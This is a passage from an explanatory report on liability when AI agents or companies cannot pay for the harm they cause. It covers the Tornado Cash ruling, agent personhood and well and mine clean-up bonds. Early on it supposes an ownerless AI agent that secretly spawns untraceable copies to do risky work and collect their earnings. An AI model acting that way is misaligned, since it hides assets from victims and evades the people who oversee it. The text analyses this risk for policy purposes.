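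The Treasury had relied on a 1977 act that lets the President block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, so the Treasury had no power to block them. According to inversecondemnation, a blog on property law, the judges reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that owning a thing requires at least "some dominion" over it. The judges accepted that the concern about hackers was legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the act.

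The ruling is narrow. It interprets one word in a sanctions law and did not give the people behind Tornado Cash any immunity. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*, a law firm's note, says prosecutors can still pursue the people and entities involved. By the time of the decision, American prosecutors had indicted two of the developers and Dutch authorities had arrested a third. Another firm's note, BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, says the reasoning would probably not apply where a group keeps some control over its software. Many blockchain projects are run by online groups whose members vote on changes, and federal courts have held that such a group can sue and be sued.

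Unlike the Tornado Cash contracts, most orphaned agents can still be controlled. The furniture shop's agent has lost its operator, but its host can delete it and anyone with its credentials can change it. An on-chain agent with its keys sealed in secure hardware is more like the contracts. But the contracts stay stored without further payment, while the agent has to keep buying computing and access to a model, so its suppliers can cut it off.

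If courts did extend *Van Loon* to a sealed agent, the Crown could not inherit it, nobody could acquire it under Fagan's rules, and a court would have trouble ordering its seizure. The coins in its wallet would be a separate question, since people clearly can own cryptocurrency. The victim's best remaining claim would be against whoever gave up control. Software does not become unchangeable by accident, and the Tornado Cash developers announced the ceremony in advance. Releasing a dangerous agent after giving up the means of stopping it would be strong grounds for a negligence claim, but the claim would help only if the victim could identify who did it and that person had money.

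### Would it help to make the agent a legal person?

If there is no owner to sue, the law could let victims sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues make the most careful case for this. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an agent could sign contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They care most about what they call addressability, which means that an agent should have a stable identity, such as a register entry or a cryptographic address, so that a court can identify it and act against it even when no responsible human exists.

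This would solve a procedural problem by giving customers a named defendant to sue, whose wallet a judge could freeze before hearing the case. It may not need new legislation. Fagan, drawing on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, describes how someone could form a limited liability company, sign an agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The model statute that many American states follow allows for dissolving a company that has had no members for 90 days. Fagan reads that rule as optional, but courts might well disagree.

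However, a victim gains nothing by suing a defendant with no money. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may be liable for. An agent with $500 that causes a $20,000 loss can cover 2.5% of the loss, if it still has the money. Moffatt waited about 15 months between asking for the refund and winning a simple claim. An agent losing $3 a day would use up its $500 in under six months, so the victim would need a freezing order almost immediately.

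Fagan adds that personhood would not make an agent easier to trace. The agent could create copies with no visible connection to itself, have them do the risky work and secretly collect their earnings, much as a dishonest human owner might. Ordinary companies also hide assets and go bankrupt. But they usually have directors who can go to prison and lenders who check their accounts, while an ownerless agent may have neither.

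Personhood could also leave victims worse off. At present, a customer can argue that the furniture shop was negligent to leave its agent running. If the shop could first turn the agent into a separate legal person with $500, the owners would say that the customer had sued the wrong defendant. Air Canada lost with a similar argument, but the shop's owners would have a statute to support theirs. Lawmakers could prevent this by refusing legal status to any agent without a substantial reserve of money to pay victims. But they could require the operator to deposit the same sum without making the agent a person.

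## Why do companies leave wells and mines for others to clean up?

A victim who can collect only $500 of a $20,000 loss must bear the other $19,500. A company that could never pay for the damage it causes also has less reason to prevent it. Economists described this problem decades before anyone deployed an AI agent, and some of their best evidence comes from oil and gas wells.

### The judgment-proof problem

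The standard account is by the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers a company that can make an accident less likely by spending on care. Let x be what it spends, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h the harm an accident would do, and w the company's assets. For society as a whole, the best level of care is the one that minimises

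x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that is liable for the harm can't pay more than it owns, so it minimises

x + p(x) · min(w, h)

where min(w, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If w is at least as large as h, the two sums are identical, and the company takes the right amount of care simply by looking after its own interests. If w is smaller than h, the company ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for. In Shavell's example, a company with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000.

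Suppose a leak from a well would do $1 million of damage to a town's water supply. The owner can choose among four levels of maintenance spending, each with a different chance of a leak.

| Spending on care | Chance of a leak | Cost to society | Cost to a company with $600,000 | Cost to a company with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $60,000 | **$10,000** |
| $10,000 | 4% | $50,000 | **$34,000** | $14,000 |
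| $30,000 | 1% | **$40,000** | $36,000 | $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 0.5% | $65,000 | $63,000 | $60,500 |

Society does best if the owner spends $30,000. The company with $600,000 spends only $10,000 and accepts four times the ideal risk. The company with $100,000 spends nothing, and other people bear $90,000 of the $100,000 in expected damage. (Like Shavell's model, the table ignores the fact that money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims. Counting it would lower the companies' costs slightly but change neither choice.)

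A lack of assets also leads companies to run businesses they shouldn't. If this well earns $20,000 before any of these costs, nobody should run it, because it costs society $40,000 even with the best care. The company with $100,000 in assets would still run it and expect to make $10,000.

The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the well leaks. The company with $600,000 would then spend $30,000 on proper care, because it expects to pay $34,000 if it skimps. The company with $100,000 would still prefer to spend nothing. A negligence rule therefore gets companies that are somewhat short of money to take proper care, but not those that have very little.

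Such companies also have little reason to buy insurance. If the company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. A government can make insurance compulsory, which tends to make companies give up activities that do more harm than good. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can observe how much care they take. Otherwise, a fully insured company may take less care than before, because it no longer risks its own assets. A surety bond reduces this danger because the surety seeks repayment from the company.

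A company may also avoid paying because nobody can find it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this "disappearing defendant" problem from the "judgment-proof" problem, in which the company has too little money to pay. Earlier writers had used the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters because a company that can pay still has reason to take less care if it is hard to trace. If victims had only a 50 percent chance of tracing the well's owner, even a company with $1 million would do best to cut its maintenance spending from $30,000 to $10,000. An anonymous operator of an AI agent has the same incentive to spend less on precautions.

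### Why it pays to wait

Every well eventually needs plugging, even if it never leaks, but its owner may no longer exist when the work is due. An owner can therefore improve its chances of avoiding the cost by waiting.

Suppose plugging costs $50,000, the interest rate is r, and the company has a chance f of failing in any year. If it puts the work off for T years, its expected cost in today's money is

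$50,000 × ((1 − f) / (1 + r))^T

At 5 percent interest, and with no chance that the company fails, a ten-year delay reduces the cost of plugging the well to about $30,700. That saving is legitimate, because the company could set aside $30,700 now and let it grow to cover the full cost. If the company also has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, its expected cost drops to about $10,700. The further $20,000 is a saving only for the company, because somebody else has to plug the well if the company fails.

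Governments often charge very little for this delay. California lets companies leave wells idle for a few hundred dollars a year, LAist reports, and about 38,800 of the state's wells are idle. In the example, the first year of delay alone saves the company about $7,100. The regulator allows the delay because the company might start producing from the well again. That is sometimes true, but the policy also benefits owners who never intend to restart production.

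Another tactic is to keep a well barely producing. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) describes complaints that Texas companies produce tiny amounts of oil or gas just to avoid paying for decommissioning. One rancher near San Angelo said she got nowhere by complaining to the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, so she cut off the power to the wells on her land. Texas also has more than 159,000 inactive wells. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill requiring companies to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). This deadline helps, but a company with a 10 percent chance of failing each year has a 79 percent chance of failing within 15 years.

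Mining companies have the same reasons to delay. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a California Law Review article, describes the law on restoring land as a bargain in which companies may use land in profitable but damaging ways now if they promise to make expensive repairs later. Those repairs can cost far more than plugging a well. If a closed mine needs $500,000 of water treatment every year forever, the company would need a $10 million fund earning 5 percent a year. Once the ore is gone, the site brings in no money to build that fund. A company that owns only that mine therefore has a strong incentive to announce a temporary pause instead of a closure.

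Many companies do clean up. Arscott (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, argued on behalf of New Mexico's independent oil producers against a proposal for larger bonds. He said companies already have a reason to clean up, because one that abandons its wells may lose its reputation, its permits and all its future profits in the state, and these losses can be much larger than any bond. As evidence, he cited a state report that operators had carried out about 95 percent of plugging and restoration in New Mexico. That percentage covers only completed work, so it leaves out the wells that nobody has plugged. His argument is convincing for a company with hundreds of productive wells, but a company with three nearly depleted wells has hardly any future profits to lose.

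### What happened when Texas required bonds

If the theory is right, small companies should change their behaviour most when a government makes them cover more of their own costs. Texas did this in the early 2000s. Until then, an operator with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead of lodging a bond, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), an analysis for state legislators. Others could pay a fee of 3 percent of the bond or give the state first claim on their equipment. Senate Bill 310, passed in 2001, was intended to replace these options with real financial assurance. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a bond's price depended on the company's finances and safety record, so the riskiest companies faced the highest premiums.

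*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effect on output. Texas operators renew their licences once a year, in a month that the Railroad Commission assigns. Each company had to comply at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards, so the rule reached all of them by February 2003. Companies couldn't choose their month, and those with different months had similar output and numbers of leases. Boomhower could therefore compare companies already under the rule with companies still waiting for it, in the same month and at the same oil price. For exits from the industry and environmental damage, he compared Texas before and after the change, then checked the results against Louisiana.

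The rule drove many of the smallest companies out of business. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives estimated exit rates for companies that were producing before 1997.

| Companies | 2001 | 2002 (rule arrives) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates the rule's effect on exits at 5 to 7 percentage points, and the comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5. The smallest fifth of companies had revenues below about $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars. The largest fifth hardly reacted, which fits Arscott's point that a bond matters little to a company with a valuable future.

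Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of companies when they came under the rule. Boomhower found no measurable drop when he ran the same test on the years before and after. New owners kept producing much of the oil. Companies in the smallest three-fifths gave up 15.6 percent of their leases to other operators that year, compared with 9 percent in neighbouring years. The rate for their best leases rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, which Boomhower thinks may have been doing more harm than good.

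The environmental improvements were large. Companies leaving the industry had been orphaning about 16 wells a month, which fell to about 3 afterwards. Measured per lease, the decline was 65 percent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 24 percent, mainly because small drillers committed fewer of them. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison.

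The findings on exits and output are the most secure because they rest on the assigned renewal dates or a sudden jump in a single year. The blowout figures are weaker. They cover the whole state, so they can't show which companies improved, and they compare the years before and after June 2001, when other things might have changed too. Boomhower reviewed the other oil and gas rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural. Orphan wells may have dropped partly because some of the riskiest companies had gone by 2003. The "before" group also includes companies that quit in 2002 rather than comply, so any wells they abandoned when they left would exaggerate the drop. But the results were similar when he included five years on each side, so this probably explains only a small part of the drop.

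The rule may also not have required every company to post a bond. The version that the House Research Organization analysed in May 2001 kept some alternatives to a bond until September 2004, but made them much more expensive. For example, it raised the 3 percent fee to 12.5 percent. If the final law did the same, some of the companies that Boomhower counts as bonded were paying a fee instead.

Boomhower roughly estimates that Texas gained $119,900, in 2012 dollars, from each well that a company didn't orphan. Of this, $109,000 comes from avoiding the risk to groundwater, and only $8,600 from avoiding the eventual cost to the state of plugging the well. He warns that these figures depend on strong assumptions, particularly about how often orphan wells contaminate water. Still, the figures suggest that most of the harm comes from leaving a well open for years, so a bond is worth much more if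 the state uses it quickly.

However, some of the companies that quit in 2002 may have been sound. In a passage that Arscott quotes, Boomhower acknowledges that a surety has to charge more than its expected losses, which can exclude companies that would otherwise operate profitably. Even so, the study is strong evidence for Shavell's theory, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, cites the study to support the claim that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

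Insurance Journal describes Texas's 2026 backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells as a record. That is hard to reconcile with figures from TIPRO (2023), a trade group for independent producers, which reports that the number fell by 8,599 between 2002 and April 2016, to 9,372. This implies almost 18,000 in 2002. The definition probably changed, since Boomhower notes that older Railroad Commission reports counted many wells whose operators were only temporarily inactive. A rule that sharply reduced orphaning in 2003 had not solved the problem two decades later, partly because many bonds cover only a fraction of the plugging cost.

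### Where old wells go

The Texas rule pushed good leases from small companies to larger ones in 2002, but in ordinary years old wells tend to move the other way. Josh Pollard, who runs a small Texas oil company, described businesses like his as "buzzards" that live on what larger companies leave behind, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells*.

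*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked transfers of oil and gas wells between companies from 1992 to 2023 in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, which together produce about 45 percent of American oil and gas. It found hundreds of thousands of transfers, usually 20,000 to 30,000 a year according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). The study excluded internal reorganisations and large corporate mergers, so most of these transfers were real changes of owner.

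Companies sell their less valuable wells more often. On average, 8 percent of wells change operators in a given year, and a well at the 25th percentile of expected future revenue is about 2 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 75th. Wells in the top quarter by expected revenue tend to go to companies larger than the seller, while other wells tend to go to smaller ones. In an interview with Resources for the Future, a research institute, Sarah Armitage said that some people in the industry describe wells sold to smaller companies as moving "down the food chain".

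Two explanations fit this pattern. Small companies may be able to run old wells more cheaply than large ones can. Or large companies may be using the sales to pass the duty to plug the wells to buyers who will probably never do it.

Suppose an old well will earn another $40,000 and then cost $50,000 to plug. A large company that is certain to plug it expects to lose $10,000 by keeping it. A small company with a 70 percent chance of failing first expects to pay only $15,000 for plugging, so for that company the well is worth $25,000. If the well sells for $10,000, the seller is $20,000 better off and the buyer $15,000. Their combined gain of $35,000 is exactly the plugging cost that they expect to leave to the state. If the small company could instead earn $60,000 from the same well because its costs are lower, $20,000 of the gain would be real. (All this assumes that the seller's duty ends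 with the sale, which is not the law everywhere.)

Armitage and her co-authors looked for signs of the second motive in wells that changed hands after the age of 15. Among wells that no longer produced anything, transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The difference persisted for up to ten years. An NBER chart shows that it varied with the size of the companies involved. The approximate figures below compare each group with wells that a large company kept.

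| Original owner | Owner kept the well | Owner transferred it to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | (baseline) | 9 points less likely to be plugged |
| Medium company | 3 points less likely | 9 points less likely |
| Small company | 4 points less likely | 13 points less likely |

The first row is consistent with large companies shedding liabilities. The last row is harder to explain that way, because the seller was already small. Perhaps the weakest small companies collect the wells that other small companies can't afford to plug. Wells on the market may also have faults that the data do not record.

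There is also evidence that some buyers have lower costs. Transferred wells were more likely to be producing at all, which suggests that some buyers can make money where the seller couldn't. But total production after a transfer was about the same as from similar wells that weren't transferred, so any benefit seems to come mostly from cheaper operation, not from extracting more oil.

The finding on plugging held up when the economists controlled for age, depth, location, past production and rate of decline, and when they looked separately at transfers that followed large mergers. Armitage nevertheless said that the analysis does not perfectly isolate the effect of a transfer. Both motives are probably present, often in the same sale, and the study doesn't show what share of transfers would disappear if buyers had to pay for plugging. But it does make it hard to argue that lower costs fully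 explain the transfers, because an efficient operator has no obvious reason to leave a dead well unplugged for ten years.

Like other small businesses, well operators can disappear without a formal bankruptcy. Armitage explained that some stop filing reports, leaving the regulator unsure who is responsible or where to find them.

### California puts a price on selling old wells

One way to test the two explanations is to make buyers cover the plugging cost and see which sales still go through. In the example, a buyer that had to guarantee the full $50,000 would value the well at minus $10,000, just like the seller, and the sale would fall through. A buyer that could earn $60,000 from the well would still want it. Requiring a full-cost bond at the time of sale should therefore stop transfers that only shed liabilities and still allow efficient ones, provided the bond itself isn't too expensive.

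California's Assembly Bill 1167, which took effect in January 2024, allows the state to approve the transfer of a low-producing well only once a bond or other financial assurance covers the full cost of plugging it and restoring the site. In the signing message, the Office of the Governor of California (2023) supported the bill's aim but warned that the requirement might create new risks with existing wells. The state's Department of Finance had opposed the bill because it expected more companies to default.

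Transfers of wells in California almost stopped after the state passed a law to prevent orphan wells. In *The Impact of California's Orphan Well Prevention Act*, Schuwerk counts more than 1,300 wells transferred in the first half of 2023 and six in all of 2024. Redwater Insights published the report with Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels. Before the law, Schuwerk reports, about 60 percent of the wells that changed hands were producing nothing, and the buyers were on average less than half the size of the sellers. Berry Petroleum transferred 367 unplugged wells to several operators. In more than half of the deals involving at least 20 wells, the buyer more than doubled the number of wells it had to look after.

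Carbon Tracker campaigns on this issue. *Statement from Rob Schuwerk*, published before the governor signed the bill, argued that many producing wells in California were "all but orphaned already". The report also relies on two sets of state records that do not fully match, and some sellers may have rushed to complete deals in 2023 while the bill was pending. These factors are unlikely to explain a fall from 1,300 to six.

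The fall is harder to interpret. If most sales had been about lower costs, more of them should have survived, so the near-halt suggests that many buyers were relying on never having to pay. But Armitage pointed out that sureties may charge small companies a lot for either of two reasons. Those companies may really be likely to fail, in which case the high price is appropriate. Or sureties may be unable to tell good small companies from bad ones, in which case the rule blocks useful sales as well. The number of cancelled sales doesn't show which explanation is right.

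The wells may also have stayed with their current owners. Schuwerk acknowledges that the law has produced no additional financial assurance for low-producing wells that remain with their current operators, whose bonds are generally small. If the current owner is a large company, the public is still better off, because that company is more likely to survive until the well needs plugging. If the owner is already financially weak, the law may prevent a stronger company from taking over its wells. Arscott predicted that owners who couldn't sell old wells under New Mexico's proposed rule would plug them early. He meant this as a criticism, but early plugging would be the best result for the neighbours. The transfer figures do not show whether owners in California have plugged wells early.

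Companies have also changed the owner without changing the operator. California Resources Corporation bought the stock of Aera, a large oil producer, and Aera remained the named operator of its wells. The regulator decided the law did not apply to stock sales. ProPublica reports that enforcing it would have produced billions of dollars in new bonds. Wendy Carrillo, the legislator who sponsored the law, said this deal was exactly why legislators had passed it.

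## How do clean-up bonds work, and why have so many been too small?

California's rule for sales is unusual because the buyer's bond has to cover the whole cost of closing the well. Most American bonds cover far less. The Interior Department estimates that closing a well on federal land and restoring the site costs about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024), a group that monitors government spending. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that bonds were worth an average of $2,122 per well, about 3 percent of that cost.

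### From permit to release

Before a company drills or digs, the regulator sets the size of its clean-up bond, either by estimating what closing the site would cost or by looking up a fixed amount in its rules. The company then deposits that sum or finds somebody to guarantee it. The regulator needs to check the amount regularly, because prices rise and sites grow. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM, 2026), the Interior Department agency in charge of drilling on federal land, has a policy of reviewing every bond at least once every five years. If a company doesn't raise a bond that is below the minimum, the agency can shut down its wells or cancel its leases, according to federal rules republished on the website CustomsMobile.

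If the company finishes the work, an inspector visits and the regulator releases the bond. Federal coal-mining law lets regulators release it in stages. They can return up to 60 percent once the company has refilled and reshaped a pit, but they keep some of the money until new plants are established, which takes at least five years. If the company doesn't do the work, the regulator claims the bond and hires a contractor.

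Who pays the contractor depends on the form of the bond.

| Form | Who pays if the company fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or certificate of deposit | The regulator already holds the money | The company can't use the money for years or decades |
| Letter of credit | A bank, when the regulator demands it | The bank may decline to renew it as the company weakens |
| Surety bond | The surety, which then pursues the company | The surety may dispute the claim or go bankrupt itself |
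| Self-bond | Nobody, beyond what the regulator can recover in bankruptcy | The promise loses its value when the company does |

Colorado prefers cash and surety bonds, according to guidance that its oil and gas regulator issued under its former name, COGCC.

A blanket bond, which can take any of these forms, is a single bond that covers all of a company's wells in an area, usually for much less than the wells would need if bonded separately. Colorado once accepted blanket bonds that came to as little as $600 a site, according to *Why Colorado's Celebrated Oil Well Cleanup Reforms Face a $3 Billion Shortfall* (2024), an article on the environmental news site DeSmog.

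What matters to the public is how much the regulator can collect after the company has failed. Suppose closing a site costs C, the company has a chance f of failing before it does the work, and it has lodged a bond of B, which is no larger than C. If the regulator manages to collect a share q of that bond, the public can expect to pay

f × (C − qB)

Suppose a well will cost $71,000 to clean up and its owner has a 30 percent chance of failing. With a cash bond of $2,122, the regulator can collect the full bond, and the public's expected cost is about $20,700. With a self-bond for the full $71,000, the regulator might recover only 10 cents on the dollar from the bankrupt company, which would make the expected cost about $19,200. The self-bond's face value is 33 times larger, but it protects the public only slightly better. A bond can therefore be too small because the amount is low or because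 the guarantor can't pay, and American regulators have had both problems.

### Federal bonds stuck at 1960 prices

The old federal minimum bonds were $10,000 for a single lease and $25,000 for all of a company's leases in one state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). The government set the single-lease figure in 1960 and did not raise either minimum for more than 60 years. To keep up with inflation, the $10,000 would have had to rise to roughly $110,000. A company could also post $150,000 to cover all its leases nationwide, which came to $750 a well for a company with 200 wells on federal land.

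In April 2024 the BLM raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, and abolished nationwide bonds. It based the new amounts on inflation and the cost of closing the median number of wells under a bond, according to its page *Oil and Gas Bonding*. The bonds were still far too small for companies with many more wells than the median. The table uses the $71,000 estimate.

| Wells in one state | Cost of closing them | Share covered by $25,000 | Share covered by $500,000 |
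|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71,000 | 35% | All of it, seven times over |
| 7 | $497,000 | 5% | All of it |
| 50 | $3.55 million | 0.7% | 14% |
| 200 | $14.2 million | 0.2% | 3.5% |

A flat minimum is too high for the smallest companies and far too low for the largest. A company with one well can post the $150,000 lease bond instead, but that is still twice the estimated cost of cleaning up the well. Setting the amount per well would solve both problems.

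The higher amounts applied to new leases from June 2024, while companies with existing statewide bonds had until June 2026 to meet them. In December 2025 the agency issued a rule to move that deadline to 22 June 2027, the deadline for existing lease bonds. *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline* (2025) explains that operators needed relief while the agency prepared a larger change. The delay was to take effect in February 2026 unless it drew significant objections. Opponents objected, and it is unclear whether the new date took effect.

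In June 2026, the BLM proposed a larger change, which would restore the $10,000 and $25,000 minimums, and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. The Interior Department announced in *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules* that it "is ending" the $500,000 requirement, but a proposal has no legal force. The BLM took comments until 24 August 2026 and appears not to have issued a final rule, so the 2024 amounts are still in the regulations.

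The BLM argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital that companies could use to produce more oil and gas. It accepts that lower bonds could weaken companies' incentive to clean up, but says officials can raise any bond that looks too small when they review it. Under its current policy, an operator with more than half its wells idle must post a bond for its full liability.

Past reviews give little reason for confidence, since the agency noted in its 2024 rule that 70 percent of statewide bonds were at the minimum. The stricter review policy is recent and may work better than the old one, but it relies on officials noticing that a company is in trouble and demanding more money when the company may no longer be able to pay. A high minimum requires companies to put up more of the money earlier.

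Some Democrats in Congress want to take the decision away from the agency. In October 2026 they introduced the Stop Orphaned Wells Act, which is meant to make companies on public land set aside money for clean-up. According to Senator Michael Bennet's press release on the bill (2026), there are more than 140,000 documented orphan wells nationwide, over 15,000 of them on federal land, compared with the National Academies' figure of just under 118,000 nationwide.

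### Colorado leaves out the plugged wells

Colorado had tried to solve the problem with a 2019 law, SB-181, which required the state's regulator, now called the Energy and Carbon Management Commission, to protect the public from the cost of closing wells. Before then, the state held $132 million in bonds, about $3,000 a well, while Carbon Tracker estimated that closing all the state's oil and gas sites could cost more than $8 billion. The commission first drafted rules that required a large bond for every well and could have raised $3 billion. Oil companies fought the rules, and the commission settled on a sliding scale.

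Under the scale, a company with productive wells can post as little as $1,500 per well. As its average output falls, it must post individual bonds for more of its wells, at up to $140,000 each, which the commission considers enough to clean up most sites. This makes sense in principle, because the companies with the least future income have to provide the most money.

In practice, DeSmog's *Colorado Gave $1.3 Billion Carve-out to Oil Companies* (2026), a joint investigation with the Guardian, found that the commission left thousands of sites out of the calculation. At an August 2022 meeting, it reports, the commission's staff told companies they could omit wells they had already plugged, even if they had not yet cleaned the soil or restored the land. The commission's written rules, ECMC (2022), however, apply to "every Well". The omitted work is often the expensive part. Curtis Shuck, who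 runs a nonprofit that cleans up orphan wells, told the reporters that restoring a site can cost twice as much as plugging the well.

The exemption mostly helped Chevron, Oxy and Civitas, which produce the vast majority of the state's oil and gas. Together they had 14,611 of these inactive wells and about 12,000 producing ones. Leaving out the inactive wells more than doubled the companies' average output per well, which qualified them for cheaper terms, and the inactive wells needed no bonds of their own. When the reporters put those wells back into the commission's formula, the total came to $1.3 billion, about nine times the $146 million the companies had posted. The reporters estimate that the $146 million covers 7 percent of the cost of closing the three companies' sites.

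The reporters calculated the $1.3 billion figure themselves, and Chevron denies avoiding its obligations. About 4,000 of the wells are also in a category that Colorado exempts from bonds in return for prompt plugging. The commission replied that it matches bonds to risk and that no state makes companies pay for every possible clean-up in advance.

That defence has some merit, because Chevron is much less likely to fail than a company with a few dozen old wells. The commission has been stricter with at least one riskier company. It ordered K.P. Kauffman, an operator accused of repeated violations, to provide $133 million over ten years for its more than 1,000 wells, according to Denver7's *Colorado oil and gas company ordered to come up with $133 million*. The company said it would fight the order.

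But a large company can sell its worst sites to a weaker one. Before 2019, businesses that now belong to Chevron, Oxy and Civitas sold dying wells to smaller operators, some of which went bankrupt. A small bond also gives a rich company little reason to clean up quickly. At their present pace, the three companies will need decades to clear their backlog.

The commission's director was supposed to review every company's bonds each year to catch such gaps. After three years, the director had not finished reviewing any company. A spokesperson partly blamed a demanding overhaul of the agency.

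According to the regulator, contractors for the three companies also falsified test results at more than 400 sites, in one case cutting a reading for benzene, which causes cancer, by 99.995 percent. The commission closed more than 200 clean-up projects on the basis of false results. If a regulator releases a bond because of false results, it no longer has that money for the clean-up when the pollution is discovered. Colorado later reduced the companies' penalties by $11.4 million, according to a follow-up by DeSmog (2026).

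Carbon Tracker counts $218 million in bonds across all of Colorado, about 3 percent of closure costs of at least $6.8 billion. It had expected the new rules to raise $1.8 billion. Jaffe (2026) reports in *Colorado losing ground in fight* that the state has a record 994 orphan wells and that operators may soon abandon another 1,200. Bennet's office counts nearly 1,400 orphan wells, perhaps because it includes those on federal and tribal land.

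Denver7 reports that the state plugged 132 orphan wells in one recent year for nearly $15 million, or about $114,000 each. At that price, the 994 wells would cost $113 million to plug and the next 1,200 about $136 million. The total is more than all the bonds Carbon Tracker counted, and many of those bonds belong to companies still in business.

### Summitville and the cost nobody planned for

A regulator who has plugged hundreds of wells can estimate the cost of the next one fairly accurately. Mines differ much more, and estimates of their clean-up costs can be wrong by enormous amounts. At Summitville, in Colorado's San Juan Mountains, a company began extracting gold in 1986 by trickling cyanide solution through heaps of crushed ore on a plastic liner. The liner leaked, and snow and rain added far more contaminated water than the company had planned to treat. The company went bankrupt in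 December 1992. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took over at once, because without constant pumping and treatment the water would have overflowed into a tributary of the Alamosa River.

Colorado held bonds of only a few million dollars, but the clean-up has cost well over $150 million, most of it public money. The bonds had been based mainly on the cost of reshaping and replanting the site if the mine worked as planned. But a mine that works as planned is more likely to have an owner who can pay for its closure. A regulator that bases a bond on the planned cost will therefore tend to have too little money when it needs the bond. An estimate for shutting down the furniture shop's agent would have the same fault if it included closing the accounts but not the refunds the agent had wrongly promised.

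Long-term water treatment adds another uncertainty, which is how much the fund's investments will earn. The $10 million fund in the earlier example of endless treatment has to earn 5 percent a year to cover the annual bill. If returns fall to 3 percent, the fund needs $16.7 million. A bond that was large enough when the mine opened can therefore become too small even if nothing changes at the site.

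Some mining bonds have paid for substantial clean-up. When Pegasus Gold went bankrupt in 1998, its sureties provided roughly $30 million for the Zortman and Landusky gold mines in Montana. That paid for much of the earth-moving and replanting, although the public has had to add money for water treatment with no end date. Published cases make bonds look worse than they are, because when a company restores a mine and gets its bond back, there is no bankruptcy or lawsuit to report. These cases are useful for understanding how bonds fail, but not for estimating how often they succeed.

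### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Federal law has required bonds for surface coal mines since 1977, but it lets states accept a self-bond from a company that passes a financial test. Many large coal companies self-bonded to save the cost of a surety. The Nation's *Big Coal Is Bankrupt. Who Will Pay to Clean Up Its Mess?* calls self-bonding a kind of subsidy and cites an estimate that it cut costs by 78 cents a ton.

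The weakness became obvious when demand for coal fell. In April 2015 Wyoming warned Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer passed the test, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Mining Faces Surety Bond Challenge Due to Finances* (2015). Alpha disputed the ruling. It filed for bankruptcy that August with more than $670 million in self-bonds in Wyoming and West Virginia, Insurance Journal (2016) reports. Arch Coal filed in January 2016, and Peabody Energy, the world's largest publicly traded coal company, filed in April. Shortly before its bankruptcy, Peabody had about $1.4 billion in self-bonds, according to WyoFile, a Wyoming news site.

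The head of the federal coal-mining regulator said that summer, in a video quoted by Insurance Journal, "There is no money behind that promise." By then, three of the country's four largest coal companies had filed for bankruptcy.

The financial test was supposed to warn states, but Wyoming got its warning only four months before Alpha filed for bankruptcy. By the time a company fails such a test, sureties are likely to refuse it or demand more collateral than it can provide. The regulator then risks pushing the company into bankruptcy by insisting on a surety bond, or ending up with nothing by waiting.

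The coal industry argues that companies with self-bonds do restore their land. The National Mining Association (2016) points out that this includes companies that have been through bankruptcy, and that the Interior Department has praised some of them for it. Arch and Peabody did replace their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy. They could do so because their largest mines still made money and creditors wanted to keep them open, so a state can't count on the same outcome for a mine that nobody wants to run.

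GAO later found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal bonds of all kinds and recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding. The practice continues in Virginia, where A&G Coal's self-bonds account for $190 million of the liability on a shared state fund, according to *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, a fact sheet from an environmental group that considers the fund too small.

### Companies that regulators can't afford to bankrupt

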